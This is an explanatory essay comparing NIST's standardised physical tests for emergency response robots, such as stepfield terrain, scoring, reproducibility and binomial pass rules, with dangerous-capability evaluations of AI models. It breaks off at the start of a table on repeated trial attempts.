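# Robot test methods as a model for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

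## What robot test methods and AI capability evaluations measure

A response robot is a remotely operated machine that emergency workers send into places too dangerous for people. Bomb technicians use them to disable explosives, and search teams use them to look for survivors in collapsed buildings. Since 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed standard physical tests of what these robots can do. AI companies and government institutes now run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack.

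In both fields, testers set a task, let the system attempt it and count the successes. A robot seller wants to show that a robot has an ability, whereas an AI developer usually wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous one, which is harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task shows that the system has the capability, and so sets a lower bound on what it can do. After a failed attempt, it remains possible that the system would have succeeded with more time or better tools.

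### Response robots and their buyers

The working definition of a response robot in NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* is "a remotely deployed device intended to perform operational tasks at operational tempos". This means the robot must arrive quickly, work at the pace of a real emergency and let its operator see and act from a safe distance. It must also either withstand harsh conditions and be repairable in the field, or be cheap enough to lose. NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots* covers ground robots of up to 500 kilograms, drones of up to 25 kilograms and aquatic vehicles of up to 100 kilograms.

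According to NIST, disaster robots were first deployed after the World Trade Center towers collapsed in September 2001. Tom Haus, a Los Angeles fire captain, watched robots fail to cross the rubble there. They "didn't have the mobility to go where we needed to go," he says in the Service to America Medals profile of Adam Jacoff, the engineer who leads NIST's robot tests. Philip Mattson of the Department of Homeland Security recalls in the same profile that people would bring a robot to an incident site and assure responders it was great. The responders did not know what it could do or how to use it.

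Buyers had little to go on besides manufacturers' claims. Jacoff told Federal News Network in 2021 that when his team began, almost twenty years earlier, there was "really no measurement science going on" for such machines. One manufacturer had used "advanced mobility" in its robot's name, but the robot flipped onto its back as soon as it reached something like a rubble pile. *ASTM Subcommittee, Competitions and New NIST Facility Support Robot Standards* (Nelson and Enright, 2016) describes a similar surprise with radio. Manufacturers claimed uninterrupted contact with the operator, but when testers drove the robots behind a large solid structure, the link was "dubious, if nonexistent". A manufacturer could make either claim in good faith, because nobody had specified what terrain "mobility" referred to or what obstacle the radio had to cope with. For the same reason, buyers could not tell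 which of two robots was better when their brochures used the same words.

The Department of Homeland Security engaged NIST in 2005 to develop the missing test methods for robots. NIST has since developed more than 50, and more than 20 have become formal standards through ASTM International, a standards body. Robot developers, emergency responders and test administrators have equal representation on the committee that approves the standards.

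### What a standard test method fixes

A standard test method is an agreed way to measure a capability. It specifies an apparatus, a procedure and a metric, without saying how anyone must build the system under test. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* describes a draft method for small reconnaissance robots that shows the parts clearly:

- The apparatus is the physical object or setting in which the test takes place. Here it is a wall 2.4 metres high with marked landing areas behind it.
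- The procedure is a script for the people involved. Someone throws the robot over the wall. An operator then drives it along a circular line, reads hazard labels on a barrel and listens for random numbers playing inside the barrel.
- The metric is the quantity that expresses the result, in this case the distance of the throw.

A repetition is one throw and the checks that follow it. A trial is a series of repetitions at one apparatus setting, scored together. A fault is an event that makes a repetition fail, such as the robot getting stuck or receiving outside help.

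The method leaves the robot's design to developers. Some changed their wheels, sprockets or materials to soften the landing, and one added a "flight" behaviour that kept the robot's heading steady in the air. An equipment specification, by contrast, prescribes size, shape, interfaces or features. NIST acknowledges that specifications help with compatibility and cost, but it has declined to write one for a "standard robot" because doing so can hinder innovation.

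*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) distinguishes benchmarks from formal standards. A benchmark is a set of standardised tests for measuring a system. The word comes from the practice of fixing a rifle to a bench and comparing the spread of several identical shots, which was more repeatable than relying on a marksman. Winfield and Studley call benchmarks informal standards, since a research community can adopt one without the drafting and approval that a standards body requires. They name NIST's robot tests as the best-known benchmarks for mobile robots. By their distinction, the tests that ASTM has approved are now more formal than benchmarks.

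Certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product or system meets specific requirements. It therefore needs a pass mark, which a test method does not have. NIST's tests measure how well a robot performs, and each group of users decides what level is good enough for its own missions. Following a standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so a robot can have a full set of scores without being certified.

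### How a dangerous-capability evaluation runs

Three kinds of organisation run these evaluations: AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators. Developers test their own models and publish the results in model reports, also known as system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, describes the evaluations as a key part of the companies' voluntary safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Among government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute first evaluated leading systems in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Ten governments and blocs, including Japan, Kenya, the United States and the EU, now belong to an international network on AI measurement. Independent evaluators, such as Apollo Research, work under tight limits, as *Expanding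 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found. Outside evaluators can often only query the model and read its output, and Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a typical run, evaluators first choose a model. They record its exact version and which safeguards are active, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Where the developer allows it, they use a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse. They then set up the apparatus, which for AI means the tasks, the software environment and the tools. A test of biological knowledge may need only a list of questions, while a test of hacking needs a contained computer network and a way for the model to type commands into it.

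The model then attempts each task, usually several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Scoring may be as simple as checking a multiple-choice answer. For open-ended work, human experts or a second AI model grade the output against a written rubric. Evaluators often give people the same tasks to provide a baseline for the model's score. McCaslin and colleagues want each report to state all of this, along with the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Many reports omit so much of this information that readers cannot judge the conclusion.

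### Five terms

The vocabulary for judging a test is much the same in the two fields. The examples below are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | With a robot | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Agreement between results when the same site repeats a test under the same conditions | A laboratory runs one robot over the same ramps on two days and records nearly the same speed. | An institute gives a model the same hacking tasks twice and sees nearly the same share solved. |
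| Reproducibility | Agreement between results when different sites run the same test on the same system | Test centres in the US and Germany send one robot up identical stairs and get matching scores. | A company and a government institute test one model on the same tasks and get matching scores. |
| Validity | The degree to which a test score tells us about performance outside the test | A robot that crosses the test terrain also crosses the debris of a real building. | A model that breaks into a simulated network could also break into a real one. |
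| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, training and computing budget used to draw out the best performance a model can give | The nearest equivalent is the expert driver whom the manufacturer sends with its robot. | Evaluators rewrite a confusing prompt and give the model a code editor. |
| Saturation | The state of a test on which the best systems score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them | Every robot clears the highest hurdle. | Every leading model answers almost every question correctly. |

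In practice, robotics papers use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" loosely. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) follows the international standard ISO 5725 in treating repeatability as a property of the test, commonly expressed as the standard deviation of repeated results. Some early robotics studies treated it as a property of the robot. In *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, Norton and Flynn (2024) apply "reproducibility" to a robot capability that a second laboratory has reproduced, rather than to agreement between two tests of the same robot. The difference matters when scores disagree, because either the system or the test may be the cause.

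A user picks twenty or more test methods to represent a mission. According to NIST, a robot and operator who cannot complete the set will probably fail at the real task, while a pair who can are "much more likely" to succeed. Results from physical tests are easier to generalise than AI evaluation scores. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a car which withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the forces involved. No comparable theory links an AI model's score on one set of questions to its behaviour on another.

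The developer's motive matters most in elicitation. NIST has each manufacturer choose an "expert" operator and takes the result as the best the robot can do, because "all incentives are aligned". The score therefore reflects both the robot and its operator. An AI developer that hopes for a low score has no such incentive, so the evaluator has to work to draw out the model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring every model the same way but allows prompts to differ, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do.

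Whether a test saturates depends partly on its design. NIST wants a "measuring stick" long enough for both the weakest and the strongest robots, so it builds apparatuses with progressively harder settings. Test administrators can raise a hurdle in minutes, whereas extending a saturated AI test requires writing harder questions.

### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

Few authors have directly compared robot testing with AI evaluation, and there appears to be no side-by-side study of NIST's robot tests and dangerous-capability evaluations. The closest work is an OECD chapter by Messina, who worked on the robot tests at NIST, Avrin and Ribeiro. They rated eight evaluation campaigns by NIST and the French metrology laboratory LNE on 18 characteristics and compared the ratings with those of 36 AI benchmarks. The campaigns were closer to real life, but the benchmarks were more consistent,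 with more of them having automated judging and exact reproducibility. Messina and colleagues find this plausible, since sponsors commission a campaign for their own application while most benchmarks have a more general focus. However, eight campaigns are a small sample, and the two institutes' work covers speech and image software as well as robots.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) approaches the subject from security engineering. It describes a warehouse robot on a test stand and a software agent with access to tools in the same terms, including the system under test, the boundary that contains it and the record the experiment produces. Its main rule is that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight fields, from civil aviation to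 pharmaceuticals, but not on robot testing.

### Three questions to ask of a test

For any capability test of a robot or an AI model, we can ask whether it gives the same result when repeated, what happens when developers prepare for it, and what decision follows from the score.

NIST promises robot buyers that test results will be comparable wherever and whenever the tests took place. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Even so, the EU's code of practice already requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility.

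The fields differ more sharply in how they treat preparation. NIST publishes its robot tests in full, keeps the materials cheap and encourages developers to practise, because the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody". The same openness is risky with AI models, because a model trained on a test's contents may score higher on it than on unseen material. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that NIST now tests AI models on data it keeps hidden from their developers. The two policies probably differ because a robot that practises on stairs usually gets better at stairs, whereas a model that memorises answers may gain nothing else. Teaching to the test is preparation that raises the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

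A robot's test score can guide a purchase or show which skills an operator should work on. A score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may affect whether a company releases a model at all. Many AI developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or withhold a model. A robot's buyer and a model's developer must each choose a cutoff, but only the developer is judging its own product.

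## How one test is built: the stepfield terrain

A stepfield is a patch of artificial rubble made of square posts of different heights, set close together so that a robot has to climb across their tops. NIST's engineers wanted rough ground that other laboratories could easily copy. By the time *Stepfield Pallets* (Jacoff, Downs and colleagues, 2008) described the design, robots had been crossing stepfields at the RoboCup Rescue competition for three years.

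The stepfield test became standard E2828 in July 2011. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Symmetric Stepfields Terrains* (2020), is 11 pages long. A marked-up copy under the test's older title, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2020), shows much of what the committee changed between the two editions.

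### The terrain, the path and the operator

In the 2011 edition, each post is 10 cm square and stands 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 cm high. The posts follow set patterns, which determine how hard the terrain is to cross. Stepfields are the most complex of three related terrains. The other two use 15-degree ramps, which join smoothly in one and meet at different heights in the other. A stepfield tests whether a robot can keep its grip, avoid rolling over and right itself after a rollover. According to ASTM, it can represent modestly rough outdoor ground or debris inside a building.

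A site can build the terrain in several widths. The companion standard for crossing ramps, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2011), matches three minimum clearances to the places where a robot might work:

- 2.4 metres for cluttered streets, car parks and building lobbies
- 1.2 metres for large buildings, stairwells and pavements
- 0.6 metres for homes, buses, aircraft and partly collapsed buildings

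NIST advises buyers to choose a clearance width that suits the place where the robot will work, not the robot's size. A robot that will search airliners should take the narrowest test, because it must turn just inside the cabin door and drive down the aisle. A later standard that also allows stepfields, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023), adds a 30 cm clearance for ducts and gaps in rubble. Under this standard, the lane's width is twice the chosen clearance and its length is at least six times the clearance.

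Two barriers on the terrain define the robot's path. On the figure-8 path, the robot always drives forward, turning alternately left and right around the barriers. The loop lets the robot cover a long distance in a small space. On the zig-zag path, the robot drives forward to the far end and then reverses back, as it might have to in a passage too tight to turn in. The figure-8 was the default in 2011, and the 2020 edition offers both. A repetition counts when the robot gets back across the start line without a fault.

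The operator sits out of sight and earshot of the terrain and so depends on the robot's cameras and sensors. During practice, the operator may watch the robot directly. Once a trial begins, any sight, sound or touch that helps the robot or its operator is a fault. The 2011 edition explicitly barred the test administrator from discussing the run with the operator, except to start it, announce faults or deal with safety. Without such a rule, an administrator at one site could warn the operator of an obstacle while an administrator at another kept quiet, and the two scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the robot.

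It is also a fault if the robot leaves the apparatus or hits it in a way that requires repair or adjustment. NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021), a booklet of test layouts and scoring forms, explains the second rule by saying that every repetition should start from the same conditions. ASTM's ban on help is strict enough that, under the 2023 endurance standard, an assistant causes a fault by tightening a safety rope to save a falling robot.

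ASTM ranks completeness as the most important result, followed by reliability and then efficiency. The booklet's form for a related driving test shows how to calculate them. Completeness is the number of successful repetitions, reliability is the percentage of attempts that succeed, and efficiency is the average speed. Suppose a robot attempts 20 laps of 15 metres in 20 minutes and completes 18. Its completeness is 18, its reliability is 90% and its efficiency is 13.5 metres per minute. The calculation uses the designed length of the path, so a robot that wanders gets no credit for the extra distance.

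NIST puts speed last because it tries not to turn every trial into a race. The 2011 edition defined a robot's capability by whether it completed the task and how fast. Under the 2020 order, rushing gains little if the robot gets stuck. A trial normally has 10 to 30 repetitions and takes about as many minutes.

### Making the terrain easy to copy

NIST chose abstract shapes over real rubble, which would be more realistic but could not be the same at any two sites. Elena Messina, then acting head of the NIST division responsible for the tests, told Dr. Dobb's that developers cannot compare results "without reproducible test environments". People can build the shapes from cheap materials available around the world, so a developer can put a copy of the terrain in its own workshop and a fire department can build one for training.

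The surface has to be consistent too, since a robot that grips rough concrete may slide on polished wood. Many of NIST's apparatuses use oriented strand board, a common building panel made from pressed wood flakes. Its friction is similar to that of dust-covered concrete. Using it gives test sites a common surface, although the 2023 endurance standard also allows plywood or a similar material for its ramps.

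Measurements were a more awkward problem because American suppliers sell timber and panels in inches and feet. A site that had to cut everything to exact metric sizes would pay more and might decide not to build the test. The 2011 edition treated metric dimensions as the standard and gave American ones as approximations. Since 2020, sites have been able to use either system as the standard. ASTM considers the differences "insignificant for the purposes of comparing test method results".

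In the 2023 endurance standard, the widest clearance is 240 cm, give or take 2.5 cm, or 96 inches, give or take one inch. One site could therefore build it at 237.5 cm and another at 246.4 cm, a difference of nearly 4%, and both would comply. At the nominal 60 cm width, the permitted range is about 6%, which could matter for a robot that barely fits. Only side-by-side trials could show whether these differences affect scores.

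Light affects the score because the operator drives by camera. A test in darkness requires 0.1 lux or less, which is almost too dark to move around in without a lamp. According to the 2011 ramp standard, a darker room would cost more to build and make no difference to the robots' cameras, which are less sensitive than human eyes. Administrators check the level with a light meter and measure again if conditions may have changed.

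The documents define a lit room differently. NIST's guide describes it as above 300 lux, about the level of an office, but a sample form in the same guide sets the limit at 100 lux. ASTM's 2023 standard uses 150 lux. For dark conditions, a form in the 2021 booklet accepts anything below 1 lux. Two sites following different documents could therefore tick the same box for rather different lighting. The meter reading, which administrators are supposed to record under the 2011 ramp standard, is more useful for comparing results.

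NIST first keeps conditions such as lighting and wetness fixed, then changes them one at a time. If a robot succeeds on dry, lit terrain and fails in the dark, its developer knows to look at the cameras or lamps. If the test had also added water, the developer would not know which change caused the failure.

ASTM also limits which scores people may compare. Results from the figure-8 and zig-zag paths are not comparable because the paths measure different capabilities. Results from different widths are not comparable either, because the clearances and distances differ. The organisation that commissions a test, which ASTM calls the sponsor, chooses the size of the apparatus and the conditions, so two sponsors can both use E2828 and get scores that should not be compared.

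All this control makes the test less like a disaster. *RB2* (Dasari, 2022) describes a related trade-off in tests of robot arms, where fixing the hardware and objects makes the numbers reproducible but the set-up less general. *Design and Implementation of a Maxi-Sized Mobile Robot (Karo) for Rescue Missions* (2020) is more critical, arguing that structured tests cannot reflect the haphazard obstacles of a real site. Karo's builders ran the robot without rehearsal on a course designed for human first responders. It performed satisfactorily but suffered much more wear than on the competition's NIST-inspired tests.

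This evidence comes from one robot, assessed by its own builders, but the extra wear suggests that a good stepfield score may be a poor predictor of how long a machine will last in the field. NIST partly addresses the problem by placing standard apparatuses inside realistic training scenarios, where testers can measure how much weather, poor light or weak radio contact reduces performance.

### Recording what was tested

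Two sites can compare results only if they know they tested the same machine. A model name such as "PackBot" or "Talon" is not enough to identify it, since buyers can order one model with different batteries, radios, sensors and arms. NIST gives every configuration its own name and records its parts, including the frequency and power of the radio. Testers weigh the robot and photograph it against a backdrop marked in 20 cm squares. They also photograph the tools and film routine jobs such as changing a battery or a track.

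Under the 2023 endurance standard, testers also record software versions and settings. Changing the robot's maximum speed, for example, could alter both how far it travels and how long its battery lasts. For battery-powered robots, testers should also note the battery's age, serial number and time in service where they can.

NIST tells testers to "freeze" the robot's configuration for the whole set of tests. An arm that helps a robot open doors also adds weight and may stop it from climbing stairs. If a manufacturer could fit the arm for the door test and remove it for the stairs, the combined scores would not describe any single configuration. Any change to the configuration therefore means repeating all the applicable tests. The exception is a robot that returns to demonstrate improvements, which takes a smaller selection of tests, including endurance, radio range and crossing ramps, to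 check that the changes have not made the robot worse at something else.

The scoring form has a line for each repetition, with the time of any fault. NIST's guide gives a fictional example from a stair test. The robot loses its right track on repetition 7, flips over on repetition 13 and drops its camera on repetition 28. On repetition 22, the administrators pause the trial to replace a safety rope, which does not count against the robot. A reader given only the score, 27 successes out of 30, could not tell that two of the three failures involved parts coming off.

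Alongside the form, NIST keeps a video with four synchronised views. At least two show the robot from different angles, and the others show the operator's screen and what the operator is doing. If a robot tips over, reviewers can see whether the operator gave a bad command, saw a misleading picture or had no chance to react. The system combines the views as it records, so nobody has to edit them afterwards.

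The results then go through five reviews:

1. The administrator and the operator check the form together straight after the trial. They decide whether to run another trial, and both initial the form.
2. The team of administrators checks that the handwritten results match the electronic copy.
3. The team goes over the data again. Across these two internal reviews, its members discuss anomalies and agree on how to handle exceptions.
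4. The robot's developer examines the electronic form and raises any objections with the test director.
5. The test director makes a final check with the video to hand, and the results enter NIST's database of robot capabilities.

The reviews should catch copying errors and inconsistent rulings on faults. They also give the developer two chances to influence the record, since the developer chooses the operator who takes part in the first review. The video and the initialled form make it harder to explain away a real failure. But the reviews examine a single test event, so an administrator who built the terrain slightly wrong could pass all five.

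The developer can also abstain from a test or withhold the results of an unsuccessful trial. NIST marks the page "ABSTAINED" in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell whether the robot failed or was never tested. NIST argues that this policy encourages developers to attempt difficult tests and learn from them. It advises buyers to treat a missing result as a failure if the test is essential to their work.

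### From prototype to ballot

NIST starts with a need that responders have described. Urban search and rescue teams alone supplied more than 100 requirements for 13 categories of robot. Each requirement must be tied to something measurable, even if only the time a task takes. NIST's engineers then build a prototype apparatus and invite responders to try it with real robots at their training sites. Competitions add many more runs, which expose weak points in the apparatus.

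In these exercises, the organisers find out whether the test is too easy, too hard or unable to separate good robots from poor ones. Tests that prove suitable go to a ballot of ASTM's response-robot subcommittee. Stepfields took about six years to go from first competition to approved standard. Other terrains took longer. Sand and gravel were still prototypes in June 2011, when NIST already listed stepfields as a standard, but both have since become standards.

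Developers, responders and test administrators on the committee each have reason to object to a different kind of bad test. Developers would notice terrain that suited a rival's wheels, responders can reject an obstacle they never meet at work, and administrators know when a design is too expensive or fiddly to build. This process gives people good reason to accept the test, but a vote cannot show that two sites will get the same score from it.

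### Do results agree between sites?

The sites needed to compare results between locations exist. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi count more than ten facilities around the world that host the full set of tests, and RoboCup (2021) counts 15, including sites being set up in Japan, Korea and Thailand. NIST's 2021 booklet has pictures of stepfields in England, the United States and Australia. NIST promises that results are comparable between sites, but according to its guide, written around 2013, all the data up to then had come from NIST itself or from events it hosted. NIST planned "calibration experiments" with the other sites.

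ASTM (2011) reminded its committees that every test method must include a statement of precision, meaning how closely results agree within one laboratory (repeatability) and between laboratories (reproducibility). The rule is still in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of the Terms Precision and Bias* (2026), and ASTM's 2025 standard for robot inspection tasks has a section on precision and bias.

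Even so, no reproducibility figures for the stepfield test have turned up in NIST's public documents or the research literature, and neither have any published studies in which the same response robot took the test at two sites. The full text of E2828, which ASTM sells for $80, may contain a figure. It may instead contain only a statement that reproducibility is still being determined, because ASTM lets a committee use that statement and postpone the study comparing results between laboratories.

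An interlaboratory study would be harder to run for robots than for most of the products ASTM deals with. ASTM's *Interlaboratory Studies Program* helps committees find volunteer laboratories, distribute samples and analyse the data. Laboratories can divide a batch of steel or fuel between them, but a robot would have to travel from site to site and would wear out along the way. Its operator would have to travel too, or the study couldn't separate differences between sites from differences between operators.

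The nearest evidence on reproducing a test at another site comes from robot arms. Norton and Flynn, whose centre in Massachusetts also hosts NIST's tests, cite Dasari's finding that performance varied by 20% when a second laboratory reproduced an experiment. Dasari concluded that precisely reproducible robot set-ups are impossible and that absolute scores on a benchmark task are therefore meaningless. This probably overstates the problem for stepfields, where the robot arrives complete and the site only has to build the terrain. But the 20% variation shows that careful people can follow the same plan and still get noticeably different scores.

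Test sites would sometimes get different results even with perfect copies of the terrain. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of succeeding on each repetition, and two identical sites each run it 30 times. Their counts would differ by at least three successes about 27% of the time, purely by chance. Researchers would therefore need many trials at each site before they could attribute a difference to the terrain.

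Repeatability can also depend on the kind of robot. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* describes an experiment with ISO 9283, an industrial robot standard for measuring how precisely a machine returns to the same position. The researchers ran the full procedure three times each on a robot arm and a humanoid. The arm's average error was 0.017 mm and barely changed between trials. The humanoid's average error and the spread of its results both varied substantially. The researchers attribute part of this to the humanoid's own limitations, but they also conclude that the procedure is not repeatable for such a machine. By the same reasoning, a comparison of stepfield sites that used only tracked robots would not show how well the test works for robots with legs.

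The standard statistics also assume that each repetition is independent and that the robot stays the same throughout. In practice, motors heat up, batteries drain and tracks loosen. As a partial check, ASTM's endurance standard has testers compare the time for each set of ten laps, because erratic times may mean that the operator's driving is distorting the result.

Computer simulation removes the variation caused by wear and carpentry, but results can still vary. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, ran one published driving test 100 times on the same self-driving software and got 100 different estimates of its risk. The test stops when its estimate looks statistically stable, but that estimate can be slightly different each time.

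Capito and colleagues define repeatability more strictly: two runs of a test must give the same answer with a probability of at least 1 − β, where β is the chance of disagreement that the tester will accept. One way to achieve this is to divide the possible scores into intervals and report only the midpoint of the interval in which the result falls. Small differences between runs then usually disappear. A sufficient number of runs is

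n = 4 ln(2/ε) / (2τ²(β − 2ε)²)

where τ is the largest acceptable error and ε is the chance of exceeding it. If we allow an error of 10 percentage points, a 5% chance of exceeding it and a 20% chance that two tests disagree, the formula gives about 74,000 runs. No physical robot could complete that many on a stepfield. Capito and colleagues developed a second method for simulated tests to address limitations of this one, and a robot buyer can accept scores that are close rather than identical. Still, a trial of 30 repetitions is far too short to provide a guarantee of this kind.

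Norton and Flynn recommend a cheaper remedy, proposed by Dasari: each laboratory tests a familiar system alongside the new one and reports which does better. If a site's terrain is slightly too slippery, both systems will do worse, but their ranking may stay the same. For response robots, each site would need access to the same reference model, and Norton and Flynn acknowledge that sharing hardware is costly. NIST's early data already had much of this protection because its own staff had tested the robots at NIST or at events they ran. A buyer can compare two robots from one such event without assuming that results agree across sites, but needs that assumption to compare a score from Maryland with one from Koblenz or Kobe.

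## How many repetitions count as proof

Even on identical terrain, chance can change a robot's score by several successes in 30 repetitions. A buyer wants to know the robot's reliability, the true share of repetitions it completes, but a short trial gives only an estimate. NIST's usual target is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. The 80% confidence means that a robot with a reliability below 80% should have at most a one-in-five chance of passing. Sponsors can change both figures depending on how well a mission can tolerate failure.

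The forms in NIST's 2021 booklet turn the target into a passing rule. A robot needs one of these results:

- 10 repetitions with no faults
- 20 repetitions with at most 1 fault
- 30 repetitions with at most 3 faults

The administrator can end a robot's first trial after 10 clean repetitions and move on to a harder setting. After any fault, the robot must do a second set of 10. If it has more than one fault by the end of that set, it must do a third. Stopping early matters because NIST wants a reliable robot to get through 20 to 30 tests in less than a week.

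### Deriving the rule

The calculation treats each repetition as a coin toss with a fixed chance R of success. The chance of exactly k faults in n repetitions then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k faults) = C(n, k) × (1 − R)^k × R^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k faults among n repetitions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the same distribution to relate the number of pass/fail tests and failures to reliability and confidence. With no failures, the relation reduces to R^n = 1 − γ, where R is the reliability and γ is the confidence. Eight repetitions without a failure would be enough for NIST's target, because a robot with 80% reliability completes eight in a row only 16.8% of the time.

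The table applies the formula to a robot with exactly 80% reliability and treats each stage of NIST's rule separately. The last column shows what would happen if NIST allowed one more fault.

| Stage | Working | Chance of passing | With one more fault allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 repetitions, no faults | 0.8^10 | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| 20 repetitions, at most 1 fault | 0.8^20 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19 | 6.9% | 20.6% |
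| 30 repetitions, at most 3 faults | 0.1% + 0.9% + 3.4% + 7.9%, for 0, 1, 2 and 3 faults | 12.3% | 25.5% |

Every figure in the last column is above 20%, so NIST's limits are the most lenient that keep each stage within the target.

In a real trial, however, the robot can pass at any of the three stages, which makes its overall chance higher than at any one of them. Adding the three percentages would count some runs twice. Instead, we have to work out the chance of passing at each stage without having passed earlier:

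- After 10 repetitions, the chance is 10.7%.
- To pass after 20, the robot must have exactly one fault in the first set (26.8%) and none in the second (10.7%). Multiplying these gives 2.9%.
- A robot that goes on to a third set already has at least two faults. It can have two and then add at most one more (10.4% × 37.6% = 3.9%), or have three and add none (18.4% × 10.7% = 2.0%). Together these give 5.9%.

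The total is 19.5%, which corresponds to 80.5% confidence. Robots below 80% reliability pass less often, and one with 70% reliability passes only 3.7% of the time. The stated 80% confidence is therefore correct for the rule as a whole, but by only half a percentage point. A sample form in NIST's guide labels the same rule "80% / 85%", possibly because each stage on its own gives more than 85% confidence.

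The chance that a robot which passed is good enough depends partly on which robots enter, so 80% confidence does not mean that this chance is 80%. Suppose 90 of 100 robots are just below the target of 80% reliability and the other ten are 95% reliable. About 18 of the weaker robots would pass, along with nine or ten of the better ones, so most of the robots that passed would be below the target.

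### Good robots that fail

A robot with 95% reliability passes about 95% of the time. It finishes after 10 repetitions 60% of the time and needs about 16 on average. But a robot with 90% reliability, well above the target, passes only 70% of the time.

The same weakness appears in a rule of thumb for testing how long equipment runs between failures. Testers run the equipment for three times the required average time between failures and allow one failure, which gives 80% confidence that the equipment meets the requirement. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, criticises this rule because it fails acceptable systems. By the standard formula for a constant failure rate, equipment that lasts twice as long as required between failures would still fail the test about 44% of the time.

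Factories that inspect goods in batches usually accept less risk of passing a bad product than NIST does. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the standard values as a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. If a good robot succeeds 95% of the time and a bad one 80%, NIST's rule rejects the good robot about 5% of the time but accepts the bad one nearly 20% of the time. A fixed trial of 40 repetitions that allows up to four faults would meet both standards, with risks of 4.8% and 7.6%. It would add repetitions mainly for the best robots, which could no longer stop after 10.

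Stricter reliability targets require many more repetitions. To show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, a robot needs 59 repetitions without a fault. To show 99% reliability, it needs 299, which takes about five hours on a stepfield at one lap a minute. By the same calculation, the number of repetitions limits how confidently testers can show that a system lacks an ability.

A short trial also cannot reliably rank two robots that both pass. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that testers need about 356 trials of each system to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A buyer who sees scores of 27 and 29 out of 30 therefore has little reason to prefer the second robot on reliability alone.

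### What the calculation assumes

The binomial calculation assumes that every repetition has the same chance of success, regardless of the previous result. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes equal probability as the simple approach when testers do not record when failures occur. Wear during a trial and differences between days can both break this assumption.

Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time on good days and 65% on bad ones, and that good and bad days are equally common. It succeeds 80% of the time on average, but it passes NIST's rule on about 48% of days instead of 19.5%, because it nearly always passes on a good day and almost never on a bad one. More repetitions on the same day would not solve this problem, but spreading them over several days would help.

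The operator can also improve during the trial. After ten laps, an operator may have learned where the robot slips, which makes later laps more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Letting operators practise on the apparatus before the trial probably reduces this effect.

### Resets

Restarting the whole trial when a robot gets stuck halfway through would waste time, so NIST's guide lets the operator leave the control station, return the robot to the start and spend up to 10 minutes on routine maintenance. Other people may help, but they can use only the tools photographed with the robot and no spare parts except items such as tape and cable ties. The robot must stay at the start point, as if the team were repairing it in the field.

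The guide allows up to three such resets in a 30-repetition trial, the same as the number of faults allowed. Under the 2021 booklet, touching the robot is a fault, so a reset counts toward the fault limit and leaves the error rate unchanged. If resets didn't count as faults, a robot could fail six times in 30 and still pass, and a robot with 80% reliability would pass a full-length trial 61% of the time.

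NIST has not always applied the same rule. According to a maintenance form printed in the guide, the trial ends whenever the operator leaves the station to inspect or fix the robot, even to change a battery. This rule would penalize a robot with minor mechanical trouble much more heavily. Under the more lenient rule, a repair may leave the robot in better condition than before the fault, so the repetitions before and after it do not quite measure the same machine. The buyer can see from the maintenance forms what broke and how long the repair took.

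### Second attempts

Developers can attempt each test as many times as they need to get a satisfactory result. NIST makes the later attempts harder: at any given apparatus setting, every trial after the first must run to 30 repetitions. This removes the chance to pass after 10 or 20. A robot with 80% reliability has a 19.5% chance in its first trial and a 12.3% chance in its second, so its chance of passing at least one is

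1 − (1 − 0.195) × (1 − 0.123) = 29.4%

If the second trial could also stop early, the figure would be 35%. The full-length rule helps, but allowing two attempts still reduces the confidence from about 80% to 71%. With five attempts, the robot would be more likely than not to pass.

| True reliability | Passes the first trial | Passes at least one of two trials |
|---|---|---|
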